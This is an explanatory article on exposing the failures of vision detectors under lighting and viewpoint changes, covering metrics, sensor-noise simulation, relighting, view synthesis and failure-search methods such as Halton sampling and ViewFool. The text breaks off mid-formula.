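# Exposing the failures of vision models with lighting and viewpoint changes, and retraining on those failures

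## What is the loop of testing, labelling and retraining?

A computer vision model takes an image and outputs information about it, such as the name of an object or the positions of people in a street. Developers train the model on a large collection of example images and then test it on other images, usually from the same collection. A model can do well on this test and still fail in dimmer light or when the camera looks down from a new height. Engineers therefore deliberately cause such failures, label each image with the correct answer, and retrain the model with those images included. This practice matters most in cars and aircraft, where people can die if the model misses an object.

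A car's pedestrian detector trained mostly on daytime pictures may find most people by day but begin to miss them at dusk. *Automatic Labelling for Low-Light Pedestrian Detection* (2025) says low light makes detection difficult because contrast is weak, features change in visibility and noise is severe, and adds that most of the available data comes from daytime. George, Khalid and colleagues (2026) measured the same problem at night in *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles*. They used EuroCity Persons, a set of 47,300 street images from 31 European cities that separates day from night but has no category for dusk. Two detectors trained on the daytime images had miss rates of 14% and 15% by day, and 20% and 19% at night. Further training on real night images reduced the night rates to 14% and 16%.

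### Labels, test sets and scores

A label, often called the ground-truth label, is the correct answer for an image. In classification, the model assigns one category to the whole image, and the label is the correct category. In detection, the model must draw a rectangle, called a bounding box, around every object of interest. The label for detection is a list of boxes, which human annotators usually draw.

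Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs agree with the labels of the training set. The test set is kept out of training, and a third part, the validation set, is used to choose between versions of the model. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018) introduced the collection, with 60% of it for training, 10% for validation and 30% for testing. Its makers cut the recordings only when the car was moving faster than 7 km/h, so that the same pedestrian would not appear on both sides of a cut. They also withhold the test labels, so outsiders send their detections to a server, which limits how often they can submit. George and colleagues reported their night results on the validation set, which is a somewhat weaker check because anyone developing a detector can see its labels.

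Accuracy, the share of answers that are correct, suits classification but is misleading for detection. Some older detectors classified every small window of an image, and *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick, 2016) reports that these could face up to 100,000 background windows for each object. At that ratio, a model that always answered "background" would be more than 99.99% accurate but would detect no objects.

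Detection scores therefore start from matching boxes. The overlap of two boxes, known as intersection over union, is the area they share divided by the total area they cover together. EuroCity Persons counts a person as found if the overlap exceeds 0.5. Suppose the true box is 40 pixels wide and the predicted box has the same size but sits 10 pixels to the side. The overlap is 30/50, or 0.6, and the detection counts. At 15 pixels it is 25/55, about 0.45, and the same prediction becomes two errors: a false positive (a box with no matching person) and a false negative (a person with no matching box). A correct match is a true positive. Two scores follow from these counts:

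- precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)
- recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

*ShadowWolf* (2025), a study of wildlife cameras, reports that one detector made 560 correct detections, 72 false alarms and 538 misses on 806 daytime images. Nearly nine in ten of its detections were correct (precision 560/632, or 0.886), but it missed about half of the animals (recall 560/1,098, or 0.510).

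The miss rate is one minus recall. It depends on the minimum confidence score that the user requires before counting a box as a detection. Lowering this threshold catches more people but raises more false alarms. Researchers in pedestrian detection therefore measure the miss rate at nine false-alarm levels, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 1 per image, and take the geometric mean. The percentages George and colleagues report are averages of this kind.

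The results also depend on which pedestrians are counted. For people taller than 40 pixels and less than 40% hidden, the two daytime detectors had a miss rate of 4% by day, which rose to 11% and 10% at night. Training on real night images brought both night rates down to 7%. The miss rate therefore rose proportionally most for people who ought to be easy to see, and the extra training reversed only about half of that rise.

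### When test conditions differ from training conditions

A test score predicts performance in use only if the images in use resemble those in the test. Distribution shift is a mismatch between the images a model trained on and the images it later receives. George and colleagues measured this shift by using a trained network to turn each image into a point in space, then computing the smallest average distance the points of one set must move to coincide with those of another. The distance was 5.6 units between two separate batches of night images and 34.8 between day and night images.

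Such a shift does not always make the task harder. In the wildlife study, detection scores generally improved on the 334 night images. *ShadowWolf* attributes this to the camera's infrared lamp, which reaches no further than 15 metres. The distant animals that are hard to detect by day are presumably not visible at night. Both the lighting and the visible animals therefore differ between day and night images. To measure the effect of lighting alone, a tester has to keep the scene the same and change only the light.

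Augmentation makes that possible. It means adding altered or synthetic images to a data set, with labels that remain correct, and it has two uses. The more familiar use is to prevent failures by training the model on more varied images than the camera recorded. During training, software randomly flips, crops or rescales images, or shifts their colours, regardless of what the model can already do.

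Altered images can also be used to test a model. A tester takes a labelled street scene in which the detector finds everyone, darkens it gradually, and records the level at which the detector first misses someone. The original labels still hold because nobody has moved, provided the alteration leaves the people intact. Changing the viewpoint is harder because every labelled box moves with the camera, so the tester needs either new labels or a three-dimensional scene from which to compute them. The loop combines testing and training by adding the images that expose a weakness to the training data, so the model's errors determine which new data it is trained on.

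Lighting and viewpoint changes differ from the better-known pixel-level adversarial noise. An attacker computes that noise against a model, adjusting pixel values until the model's answer changes, often while the picture looks the same to a person. A lighting change such as dusk occurs without an attacker. Unlike a pattern of altered pixels, dusk can also be described in ordinary terms, so an engineer can reproduce it, estimate how often cars will encounter it, and photograph more of it.

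### The loop as a procedure

*Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) describes the loop briefly for synthetic road scenes: generate images that the model gets wrong, add them to the training set, retrain, and repeat. In full, the loop for the detector at dusk has six steps.

1. Decide what may vary and what counts as a failure. The set of all permitted settings is the condition space, which here might cover the time of day, the camera's height and angle, and the pedestrian's distance. The criterion might be a single missed person, or a score below a limit; Dreossi and colleagues used a precision or recall under 0.75 on an image.
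2. Produce images at settings chosen from that space, by rendering, by altering photographs or by driving at dusk with a camera, and run the detector on them.
3. Keep every image on which the output fails the criterion, together with its settings. These are the failure cases.
4. Give each failure case its ground-truth label (the boxes) and a cause label, a description of the condition held responsible, such as "low sun" or "seen from above".
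5. Retrain the detector on its original data plus the labelled failures. Training may start from scratch or continue from the current weights, which is called fine-tuning.
6. Test the new detector on images used neither for training nor for choosing the repair, some at dusk and some in the conditions it handled before. Then return to step 2 with the new detector, until failures are rare enough or too expensive to find.

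Step 4 is difficult because the boxes must be correct, and people are hardest to see in the images that the loop collects. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* reports that deleting a quarter of the boxes from the training labels raised the miss rate from 9.4% to 11.7%. Training can treat an unlabelled person as background, so if an annotator overlooks the same dim figure as the detector, retraining can reinforce the error.

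The cause label often begins as a guess. The same work found that at night recall dropped for pedestrians closer than 8 metres, and suggested that the car's own headlights were leaving very bright spots on their lower bodies. That would explain the drop, but confirming it would take a test in which only the headlights change.

Another experiment from the same 2018 work shows why step 6 needs old conditions as well as new ones. It compared three versions of one detector design, trained on night images, day images and a mixture, and tested each on both day and night images. The day and mixed sets were reduced because night images were scarce.

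| Training images | Miss rate at night | Miss rate by day |
|---|---|---|
| Day only | 33.4% | 14.5% |
| Night only | 18.6% | 21.3% |
| Day and night | 23.1% | 14.6% |

Training on the mixture lowered the night-time miss rate by about ten points and barely raised the daytime rate. Training on night images alone lowered the night-time rate further, but that detector missed far more people in daylight than the day-trained one. An engineer who retrained the day-trained detector on night images alone would therefore have caused a regression, which is a failure in a condition that the model handled before retraining. A test at night would not have revealed it. George and colleagues report only night results for their retrained detectors, so it is unclear whether retraining made them worse by day.

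Even the detector trained on night images did worse at night than the day-trained detector did by day. Darkness destroys some of the information in a picture, and retraining can't restore it. These were 2018 detectors with deliberately small training sets, but the 2026 measurements of newer detectors still show a gap between day and night.

### Two origins

Training on errors predates today's neural networks, and in object detection it goes back at least to Sung and Poggio's *Example-based Learning for View-based Human Face Detection* (1994). A face detector needs examples of non-faces, which can be almost anything. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, this method starts by training on all the faces and a small random set of background pieces. The developer then runs the detector on more images, collects the places where it wrongly detects a face, adds them to the background examples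 and trains again. Rowley, Baluja and Kanade used the same scheme with a neural network in *Human Face Detection in Visual Scenes*, and valued it because they did not have to choose by hand a set of non-faces that covered every possibility.

The technique became known as hard-negative mining, or hard-example mining when it covers objects as well as background, and it spread to pedestrian detectors, among others. Researchers proved that a form of it reaches the best solution for the whole data set when used with support vector machines, one family of models. Shrivastava and colleagues note that the usual version for neural networks ran for a single round and had no such proof. Their own version has a much shorter cycle. At each small update, it scores thousands of regions in one or two images and learns only from those with the largest errors.

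Mining of this kind searches only existing labelled images, so it cannot find a failure at dusk if none of those images were taken at dusk. Creating new cases has a closer precedent in program design.

*Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (2006), by Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, presented a system in which a programmer writes a partial program and a specification of what it should do, and software fills in the rest. The method behind such systems is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, which *CounterExample Guided Neural Synthesis* (2020) describes as two alternating phases. A synthesiser proposes a program that meets the specification on a few inputs. A verifier then looks for any input on which the program violates the specification. If one exists, it is added to the list of inputs and the synthesiser tries again. If none exists, the program is correct.

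In a toy example, the task is to fill the blank in "x times blank" so that the result always equals x plus x. With zero as the only test input, every number works, and the synthesiser might propose 7. The verifier finds that x = 1 gives 7 instead of the required 2. With x = 1 added to the test inputs, only 2 works, so the synthesiser proposes 2 and the verifier finds no more counterexamples.

Dreossi and colleagues described their own loop as an instance of this method, with a vision model replacing the program. But machine learning differs from program synthesis in ways that Jha and Seshia (2015) help explain in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*. Program synthesis works from a formal specification, usually assumes that its examples are labelled correctly, and aims for an exact solution, whereas machine learning usually has no formal specification and tolerates noisy labels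 and some errors. No formula defines a pedestrian, and no verifier can check every image a camera might take. If a search for failures at dusk finds none, the detector may be sound, or the search may have looked in the wrong places.

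## How are lighting and viewpoint changed in an image?

The second step of the loop requires images of conditions missing from the existing data, such as a familiar street at dusk or seen from a higher camera. The easiest way to make them is to apply a formula to every pixel of a photograph. More faithful methods simulate the camera's sensor, calculate how light travels through a three-dimensional scene, or use a generative model to repaint the picture. Some of these methods leave the ground-truth labels correct, while others require new ones.

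### Brightness, contrast, gamma and colour

With pixel values x running from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the basic lighting changes are:

- contrast and brightness: new x = c·x + b
- gamma: new x = x^(1/γ)
- colour: the first formula, with a different c for red, green and blue

A gamma of 2 raises a dark pixel value of 0.04 fivefold, to 0.2, but a bright value of 0.64 by only 25%, to 0.8. Raising red and lowering blue imitates warm evening light. These operations take almost no computing time and leave the bounding boxes correct.

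Their weakness is that they act on a finished photograph, whose values are no longer proportional to the light because the camera applies a tone curve that brightens dark areas before saving the file. Yoshimura, Otsuka and colleagues (2022) point out in *Rawgment* that changing contrast or brightness after this step can produce images that no camera could capture at any light level.

Suppose the tone curve is a gamma of 2, and the sensor records 0.04 for a dark coat and 0.64 for a pale wall. The photograph then shows 0.2 and 0.8. Subtracting 0.1 from both pixel values gives 0.1 and 0.7, which correspond to sensor values of 0.01 and 0.49. The coat has lost three quarters of its light and the wall less than a quarter, whereas dimming the lamp that lights both would have reduced their sensor values by the same proportion.

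The remedy is to change the sensor's raw values, before any processing, and apply the tone curve afterwards. Yoshimura and colleagues trained a person detector on 18,880 images, mostly in ordinary light, and tested it on 2,800 very dark or high-contrast ones. They measured average precision, which combines precision and recall, and averaged it over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. With a simple gamma curve, making random colour changes before the curve instead of after it raised the score from 19.3% to 40.9%. However, making the changes after a more elaborate processor, which experts had tuned for human viewers, gave 45.2%. The best raw-data version, with realistic noise and a better tone curve, reached 48.1%, about three points higher than this conventional processing.

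### Sensor noise

Raw data also let the tester model the noise accurately. Photons arrive at random times, so a pixel that receives 10,000 photons on average records slightly more or fewer in each exposure. The count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. With photon noise alone, the signal-to-noise ratio for an average of N photons is therefore √N.

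| Pixel | Signal | Noise | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Same scene with 1/100 of the light | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Daytime pixel divided by 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 |

The divided image is as dark as the real one but has only a tenth of the noise. A detector that works on darkened day images may therefore still fail on real night images.

Software can add the missing noise. If the light falls to a fraction p, the noise variance should fall from N to p·N, but scaling the pixel value reduces it to p²·N. The software therefore adds noise with variance p(1 − p)·N. In this example, that is 0.01 × 0.99 × 10,000 = 99, which raises the variance from 1 to 100 and the standard deviation to 10. The full formula from Yoshimura and colleagues also covers noise from the camera's electronics, which does not shrink with the light and so matters most in the dark. They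 measured it by repeatedly photographing a colour chart at several exposures and amplifier settings.

In *Making the Discrete Continuous*, Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026) darken raw images by converting each pixel's value into the number of electrons that light released there, randomly removing some of them and converting the result back. They compared people photographed in low light with artificially darkened people of similar size and brightness. A detector trained on raw images scored 0.30 on the real low-light images, 0.31 on those darkened with realistic noise and 0.33 on those darkened by simple division. Simple division therefore made the test slightly too easy. The differences are small, though, and similar average scores do not prove that the detector makes the same mistakes on real and artificially darkened images.

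The camera's gain, or how much it amplifies the signal, mattered far more. Pais and colleagues darkened images of 500 well-lit people in steps, first leaving the gain unchanged and then raising it to compensate, as an automatic camera would.

| Average electrons per pixel on the person | Score, gain unchanged | Score, gain raised |
|---|---|---|
| 2,986 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 101 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 14 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
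| 3 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

The detector found no people below 3.5 electrons with the gain unchanged, but lost about a third of its score with the gain raised. Most of the drop therefore came from low output values, which a camera can correct, and the rest came from lost photons. A test that darkens images has to specify how the camera would respond.

Raw data are scarce, however. Pais and colleagues note that labelled raw collections hold thousands of images, while a standard collection of ordinary photographs holds a million. Most detectors also start from weights trained on ordinary photographs, and *ILLRAW* (2026) reports that moving them to raw input creates a domain gap. A tester can avoid that gap by running the altered raw data through the camera's normal processing. Software can also estimate raw values from a finished photograph by reversing the processing, but it cannot recover what the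 camera did not record.

### Clipped highlights, glare and shadows

An image often doesn't record how bright its brightest areas were. A sensor has a maximum value, say 1, and records everything brighter as 1, which is called clipping. If the true brightness of a white van is 1.6 and that of a lamp is 8, both are recorded as 1. With a quarter of the light, the van should drop to 0.4, while the lamp, at 2, should still clip to 1. But dividing the recorded image by four gives 0.25 for both.

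Glare occurs when light from the sun or a headlight scatters in the lens and brightens the surrounding pixels. If a pedestrian has a pixel value of 0.04 against a background of 0.06, adding 0.30 of glare raises these to 0.34 and 0.36, so the background goes from 50% brighter than the pedestrian to 6% brighter. Software can imitate glare by blurring the bright areas and adding the result to the image, but a convincing imitation needs the true brightness of those areas, which clipping has removed.

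Shadows are harder still, because they depend on the shape of the scene. A formula that treats every pixel alike can make a shadow darker or lighter, but it can't lengthen the shadow to match a lower sun or turn on a street lamp. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) object to artificially darkened driving images in *DarkDriving* because such images don't capture the changing lights of vehicles and streets.

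The team instead filmed the same scenes by day and by night. On a closed test field, an automated car followed the same path each time while other cars stood in fixed places. The team kept pairs of images taken within five centimetres of each other, under 12 combinations of street lamps and vehicle lights. After eight days of filming and a manual check, 9,538 pairs remained. The night images have real noise and real lamps, but the field had little traffic. The team also labelled only cars, so the pairs can't be used to test how well a detector finds pedestrians.

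### Calculating the light

Physically based rendering calculates an image from the shape of the scene, its materials and its light sources. Liang, Gojcic and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionRenderer*, give the equation behind it. The light leaving a surface point p towards the camera is

L_out(p, ω_o) = ∫ f(p, ω_o, ω_i) · L_in(p, ω_i) · |n·ω_i| dω_i

The integral adds up the light L_in arriving from every direction ω_i. The function f gives the share that the material reflects towards the camera, in direction ω_o. The last factor is the cosine of the angle between the incoming light and n, the direction the surface faces.

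Because of this cosine, surfaces don't all dim equally as dusk approaches. When the sun is 60 degrees above the horizon, a flat road receives 0.87 of the sun's full strength and a vertical wall facing the sun receives 0.50. At 10 degrees, the road receives 0.17 and the wall 0.98. Ignoring how much the air weakens a low sun, the road has lost four fifths of its direct light and the wall now receives nearly twice as much.

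In a simulated town, a tester can change the light and nothing else, because the renderer has all the information needed to redraw the scene. *ReLumix* (2025) did this in the driving simulator CARLA. It recorded 75 scenes, each a 75-second drive among 10 to 20 other vehicles, and replayed every drive under ten lighting variations, such as a clear sunset and a rainy night. This produced over 1.12 million frames, and each vehicle follows the same path in every variation. A renderer can also draw the boxes around objects, since it tracks which pixels belong to which object.

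For real streets, software has to estimate such a description. *Sun Off, Lights On* (Tzevelekakis, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) starts from a single daytime photograph. Neural networks estimate the distance, orientation and material of each visible surface, and another network finds lamps, headlights and other sources that could shine at night. The software removes the sun, switches on a random selection of the sources and traces their light. Lights on the same car can share one setting, and the lamp colours come from measurements of real lamps at night.

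The quality of the result depends on how accurate the estimated scene is. One photograph doesn't show what is behind a parked car, and the first reconstruction often contains false surfaces there. These block the simulated light and cast false shadows, so the method removes them and repairs the gaps. Tzevelekakis and colleagues also had to assume that a network trained on indoor materials works outdoors, and they set the ranges for lamp strength from experience. The daytime labels carry over to the night image. Zhang (2025), in the thesis *NPSim*, gives this as a main reason for starting from daytime pictures, since annotators make more errors on real night images.

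### Relighting with diffusion models

A diffusion model generates a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. It has learned from many examples what real images look like, so it can produce plausible shadows and reflections without calculating them. Liang and colleagues use two such models for video. The first estimates maps, called G-buffers, of depth, surface direction, base colour, roughness and metallic shine. The second generates the relit video from these maps and a panoramic picture of the new lighting.

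Liang and colleagues trained the first model on 150,000 synthetic clips, then used it to estimate the maps for about 150,000 clips of real places. They trained the second model on both sets because synthetic clips alone had biased the output towards a synthetic look. It is also difficult to find the same real scene under two kinds of light. *RelightVid* (2025) therefore uses a real video as the target and artificially relights it to make the input, so the model learns to produce realistic frames.

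A generated image can look realistic but depict the wrong scene. Wang and colleagues tested five methods that turn night images into day images, a technique meant mainly to improve a camera's input at run time. ControlNet, a diffusion-based method, did best on three of the four measures computed from the output image alone. It came last on all three measures that compare the output with the real daytime photograph, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to invented detail. A model that turns day into night could likewise paint over a distant pedestrian, and the box copied from the daytime image would then mark empty road.

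Taking the geometry from a conventional renderer can reduce this risk. *RGBX-Next* (2026) describes models that turn rendered G-buffers into realistic video frames. A tester then knows the positions of objects in advance, but still has to check that the generated frames match them.

Video frames must also be consistent with one another. *FrameDiffuser* (2025) notes that single-image models lack this consistency, while video models such as *DiffusionRenderer* must generate a whole sequence at once. Whole-sequence generation is enough for running a detector on recorded frames, but not for simulating a car whose steering determines what its camera sees next. *FrameDiffuser* therefore generates each frame from the preceding ones, but requires training a separate model for each environment.

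### Crops, rotations and homographies

The simplest viewpoint changes move pixels around within a photograph. Cropping and enlarging imitates a longer lens, and rotating the picture imitates a camera tilted to one side. Software can move the bounding boxes by the same arithmetic, but rotation makes them less accurate. If a box 40 pixels wide and 100 high is turned by 10 degrees, the upright box needed to enclose it is about 57 by 105 pixels, which is about 50% larger in area even though the person is the same size. Fitting a tight box around the rotated person requires the person's outline.

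Enlarging a picture also differs from moving the camera closer, because it enlarges everything by the same factor. Driving five metres forward doubles the apparent size of an object that was 10 metres away, but enlarges one that was 50 metres away by only 11%.

For a camera that turns, the right tool is a homography, a 3 × 3 matrix that sends each pixel to its place in the new view. The derivation shows when it is exact:

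1. Write the pixel as p = (u, v, 1), and let d be its depth. Its position in space is d·K⁻¹·p, where the matrix K contains the focal length and the image centre.
2. If the camera only turns, a rotation matrix R gives the point's new position relative to the camera. Projecting it back yields d·K·R·K⁻¹·p.
3. Multiplying all three numbers by the same factor does not change the pixel they describe, so d drops out. The matrix K·R·K⁻¹ works for every pixel, near or far.
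4. If the camera also changes position, the result gains a second term, K·t, where t describes the movement. The depth no longer drops out, and pixels at different depths need different shifts.

A flat scene is an exception, because the plane determines the depth of each pixel. A homography can therefore show an empty road or runway from a new position, but it will distort anything standing on it. Even when the camera only rotates, parts of the new view lie outside the original photograph and remain blank.

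### Parallax

Parallax is the difference in how far near and distant objects shift in an image when the camera changes position. In the pinhole camera model, an object at sideways position x and depth z appears at the horizontal pixel u = f·x/z + c, where f is the focal length in pixels and c is the image centre. Moving the camera sideways by 0.3 metres changes u by f × 0.3/z. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object at 10 metres shifts by 30 pixels and one at 50 metres by 6. Sliding the whole photograph sideways can't reproduce this because it shifts every object by the same number of pixels.

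The old boxes are now wrong at every distance. A person half a metre wide covers 50 pixels at 10 metres and 10 pixels at 50 metres. In both cases the shift is three fifths of the person's width, so the old and new boxes overlap by only 0.25. If a detector drew the box in the right place, its overlap with the old box would fall below the usual threshold of 0.5, and the tester would wrongly record a failure.

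The 24-pixel difference between the two shifts also changes what is visible. A pedestrian may disappear behind a parked van or emerge from behind it. The original photograph has no pixels for the newly visible part, so any method that starts from that photograph has to fill in the missing pixels.

### Three-dimensional models

With a full three-dimensional model, the tester can place the camera anywhere and compute exact labels. *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering* (Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) treats the renderer as a function that takes a list of settings and produces an image. The settings can include the position and colour of objects, the lighting and the camera's pose. The renderer is also differentiable, meaning that it can calculate how a small change in each setting would alter the pixels,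 which helps in searching for failures.

An experiment from 2016 tested how realistic such renderings need to be. Its task was to estimate the angle from which a camera sees a car. Real photographs cover the angles unevenly, because photographers prefer certain views. The researchers placed virtual cameras around 91 detailed car models, one for every degree at five heights, and varied the direction, strength and colour of the light. They then added renderings of three quality levels to a training set of real photographs:

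- simple materials under uniform light
- complex materials under uniform light
- complex materials under directional light with random position, colour and strength

The error fell with each improvement in rendering quality. The simplest renderings increased the error once they made up most of the training set, but the better ones did not. However, the last improvement made the lighting both more varied and more realistic, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of variety and realism.

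In the main comparison, a network trained on real photographs had a median error of 16 degrees on other photographs from the same collection. Adding renderings reduced this to 11 degrees, while adding a second set of real photographs reduced it only to 15. Part of the benefit came from covering angles that were rare in the photographs. On a test set that represented all angles equally, the network trained on photographs had an error of 26.5 degrees, and adding 2,000 renderings chosen to cover the rare angles reduced it to 16.

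Renderings could not replace photographs entirely. With the training set fixed at 5,000 images, replacing a quarter or half of the photographs lowered the error from 16 to 14 degrees, but using renderings alone raised it to 22. The networks were small by today's standards, but realism remains a problem, since Liang and colleagues found a synthetic look when they trained on synthetic clips alone.

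### Radiance fields and Gaussian splatting

Building a detailed model of a real street by hand is slow, so researchers reconstruct streets from photographs taken at several positions. A neural radiance field is a network that takes a position in space and returns the colour and density there. Training adjusts the network until its rendered views match the photographs, and it can then render views from other positions. Zhang notes that the method requires heavy computation and generalises poorly to new scenes. Gaussian splatting represents the scene as many soft, coloured blobs. It trains faster and can render in real time.

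Recent systems for driving scenes divide the scene into a static background, distant regions and moving objects, so that cars and people can move separately. They also track each object's position, which helps in computing new bounding boxes. Because these methods represent depth, they can reproduce parallax. But a recording made from one lane shows little or nothing of the far side of a parked car, so a view from the pavement would depend on guesswork. Generative models can fill such gaps, though Zhang warns that they represent three-dimensional structure poorly, which can cause errors in new views.

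Changing the light is a separate problem because radiance fields and Gaussian splats typically store the light of the original recording as part of the scene, as Liang and colleagues note. If the sun was shining, its shadows stay on the road wherever the camera goes. According to *Nighttime Autonomous Driving Scene Reconstruction with Physically-Based Gaussian Splatting* (2026), earlier driving reconstructions mostly dealt with normal light and left night largely unexplored. Its method adds physically based rendering to the splats to model the complicated lighting of night streets.

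### When the labels stop being correct

Software redraws the boxes after a viewpoint change by projecting every object into the new image and comparing depths. An object is hidden where another surface lies closer to the camera along the same line of sight. The labels must exclude anyone who is now fully hidden and include anyone who has come into view. Partly hidden people require a rule, such as the limit of 40% hidden that George and colleagues applied in one of their comparisons.

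As a rough check on realism, Jain and colleagues measure how different each altered image looks from the original and give less weight to those that differ more. This helps exclude broken images, but it also penalises a realistic view from the other side of the street.

When a daytime image is darkened, its original labels can be more accurate than those an annotator could draw on a real night image. Pais and colleagues found that, under strict overlap limits, the detector scored higher on darkened images than on real dark ones. They suggest that the daytime boxes may have been more accurate, though the detector may also have been sensitive to some remaining difference between the darkened and real dark images.

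In extreme darkness, however, a correct box can mark a person who left little or no visible trace in an ordinary version of the image. Yoshimura and colleagues could label their darkest test pictures only by adjusting the processing of each raw file, often several times. Counting a missed person in such an image as a failure penalizes the detector for lacking information that the camera didn't provide, and training on the image may teach the detector to report people where there is only noise. A tester can set a minimum signal level and ignore people below it when scoring and training. A car could still hit those people, so it would need better headlights or another kind of sensor.

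## How are the conditions that make a model fail found?

A renderer can show a street at any hour and from any camera position, but each image takes time to compute and covers only one setting. The tester therefore has to choose which settings to try. The simplest methods choose them without using the model's results. Others use the results on earlier images to choose the next settings, which can reveal rare failures with far fewer images.

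### Grids, random draws and Halton points

A camera has six parameters: three for its position and three angles for its orientation. Trying every combination of ten values for each parameter takes a million images of a single object, or 28 hours at a tenth of a second per image. Even then, the ten horizontal angles would be 36 degrees apart, so the search could miss a failure region 20 degrees wide. Halving the spacing for every parameter would take 64 million images.

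Random sampling draws each setting independently. If the model fails in 0.1% of the condition space, 1,000 draws all miss that region with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 0.37, so they have about a 63% chance of finding it. With 3,000 draws, the chance rises to 95%. For a region of a given size, the number of draws needed doesn't depend on the number of parameters, which is a major advantage over a grid. Smaller regions need more draws, and one that covers a millionth of the space would need about three million for the same 95% chance.

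Random points also form clumps and leave gaps. Low-discrepancy sampling spreads them more evenly, so that any box within the space receives roughly its fair share of points. The Halton sequence does this by writing the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on in a prime base and mirroring the digits behind the point. In base 2, the number 2 is "10", which becomes 0.01, or one quarter. Each parameter has its own prime:

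- base 2: 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8
- base 3: 1/3, 2/3, 1/9, 4/9, 7/9

If the first parameter is a time between 17:00 and 21:00 and the second is a camera height between 1 and 4 metres, the first test is at 19:00 from 2 metres and the second is at 18:00 from 3 metres. The tester can stop at any point and still have fairly even coverage. A grid of 100 points covers only 10 different times and 10 different heights, whereas 100 Halton points cover 100 of each. With many parameters, the sequence uses larger primes and needs more points to fill the space evenly.

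### Learning from earlier results

Cross-entropy sampling shifts the random draws towards settings that cause trouble:

1. Choose a starting distribution over the settings, such as all times from 16:00 to 22:00 with equal probability.
2. Draw 100 settings, render them and compute the model's loss on each. The loss is the number that training tries to reduce, and it is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability.
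3. Keep the ten settings with the highest loss.
4. Fit a new distribution to those ten. If they lie mostly between 19:30 and 20:30, so will most of the next draws.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the distribution stops moving.

The search needs a graded score such as the loss, because a pass-or-fail result can't guide it until it finds the first failure. It can also narrow too early to one group of failures and miss another. *Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes a testing tool called VerifAI that offers this method and starts from a distribution the engineer supplies.

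Bayesian optimisation chooses one setting at a time. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the results so far. For every untested setting, this model gives a predicted loss and an uncertainty, which grows with distance from the tested settings. The method next tests the setting with the highest score, which might be the predicted loss plus twice the uncertainty. Suppose the prediction is 0.8 ± 0.1 for dusk, which the tester has tried often, and 0.5 ± 0.3 for dawn. The scores are 1.0 and 1.1, so dawn comes next. Fitting the model takes computing time and becomes unreliable when many parameters vary, so the method suits tests with few parameters and slow runs, such as a complete simulated drive.

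### Gradients through the renderer

With a differentiable renderer, the tester can calculate how to change the settings instead of inferring it from samples. Let θ be the list of settings, x the image and L the loss. By the chain rule,

∂L/∂θ = (∂x/∂θ)ᵀ · ∂L/∂x

The renderer supplies the first factor, which is how each pixel changes with each setting. The vision model supplies the second, which is how the loss changes with each pixel. Attackers who compute pixel-level noise use only the second factor.

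Jain and colleagues adapted three of those pixel attacks to scene settings. The simplest moves every setting by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss: new θ = θ + α · sign(∂L/∂θ). The second also uses the size of the gradient, and moves the settings back into the permitted range whenever a step takes them outside it. The third searches for the smallest change that makes a wrong class score higher than the correct one. Each attack took five steps.

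They compared these attacks with simply trying five poses per object and keeping the most damaging one. The classifiers had to recognise 12 kinds of object, such as buses and benches.

| Search | Accuracy of VGG-16 | Accuracy of ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original images) | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| Best gradient attack | 48.5% | 46.8% |
| Random, within 43 degrees | 58.2% | 52.0% |
| Halton, within 43 degrees | 27.4% | 38.3% |
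| Random, within 17 degrees | 83.0% | 74.9% |
| Halton, within 17 degrees | 75.7% | 79.3% |

Halton sampling over the wide range did the most damage to both networks, even though the gradient attacks could also alter the object's shape slightly. Sampling produces five images for every one it keeps, which Jain and colleagues consider inefficient, but the gradient attacks also rendered an image at each of their five steps and had to compute gradients as well. With only five points, Halton's lead over random sampling may partly reflect which angles the sequence happened to include. In the narrow range, random sampling did more damage to ResNet-50 than Halton sampling did.

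The range of conditions searched mattered at least as much as the search method. A wider range contains more failures, but also more views that a person might find odd. Jain and colleagues therefore showed images from their gradient attacks to 30 people, who named the object correctly 98% of the time. The images still contained the information needed to recognise the object, so they were fair tests.

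Another of their experiments shows why a search should vary several parameters together. A car detector had an average precision of 99.4% on the original street scenes. Shifting the cars reduced this to 99.2%, rotating them to 98.2%, and doing both to 82%. A tester who varied one parameter at a time would have concluded that the detector was barely affected by either change. Changing the lighting did not affect the accuracy of the object classifiers at all, but that result is weak evidence about streets at dusk, because the software rendered a single object and pasted it onto a background.

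### ViewFool

Computing gradients requires access to the model's weights and can take a great deal of memory. In *ViewFool*, Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022) represented objects as neural radiance fields and found that computing gradients through the renderer would take more than 300 gigabytes of graphics memory for one 400 × 400 pixel image. They instead used an evolution strategy, which needs only the model's outputs.

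An evolution strategy keeps a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution over the settings. It draws settings from this distribution, measures the loss at each and moves the mean towards the draws with high losses. Suppose the camera's elevation has a mean of 40 degrees and a standard deviation of 10. A draw at 30 degrees gives a loss of 0.2 and one at 50 degrees gives 1.4. Multiplying each loss by its draw's difference from the mean and averaging gives (0.2 × −10 + 1.4 × 10)/2 = 6. With a step size of 1, the mean moves to 46 degrees. The standard deviation grows if draws far from the mean have the higher losses and shrinks if nearby ones do.

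ViewFool applies this to all six camera parameters. Its aim is to find the distribution p over viewpoints v that maximises

E[L(f(R(v)), y)] + λ · H(p)

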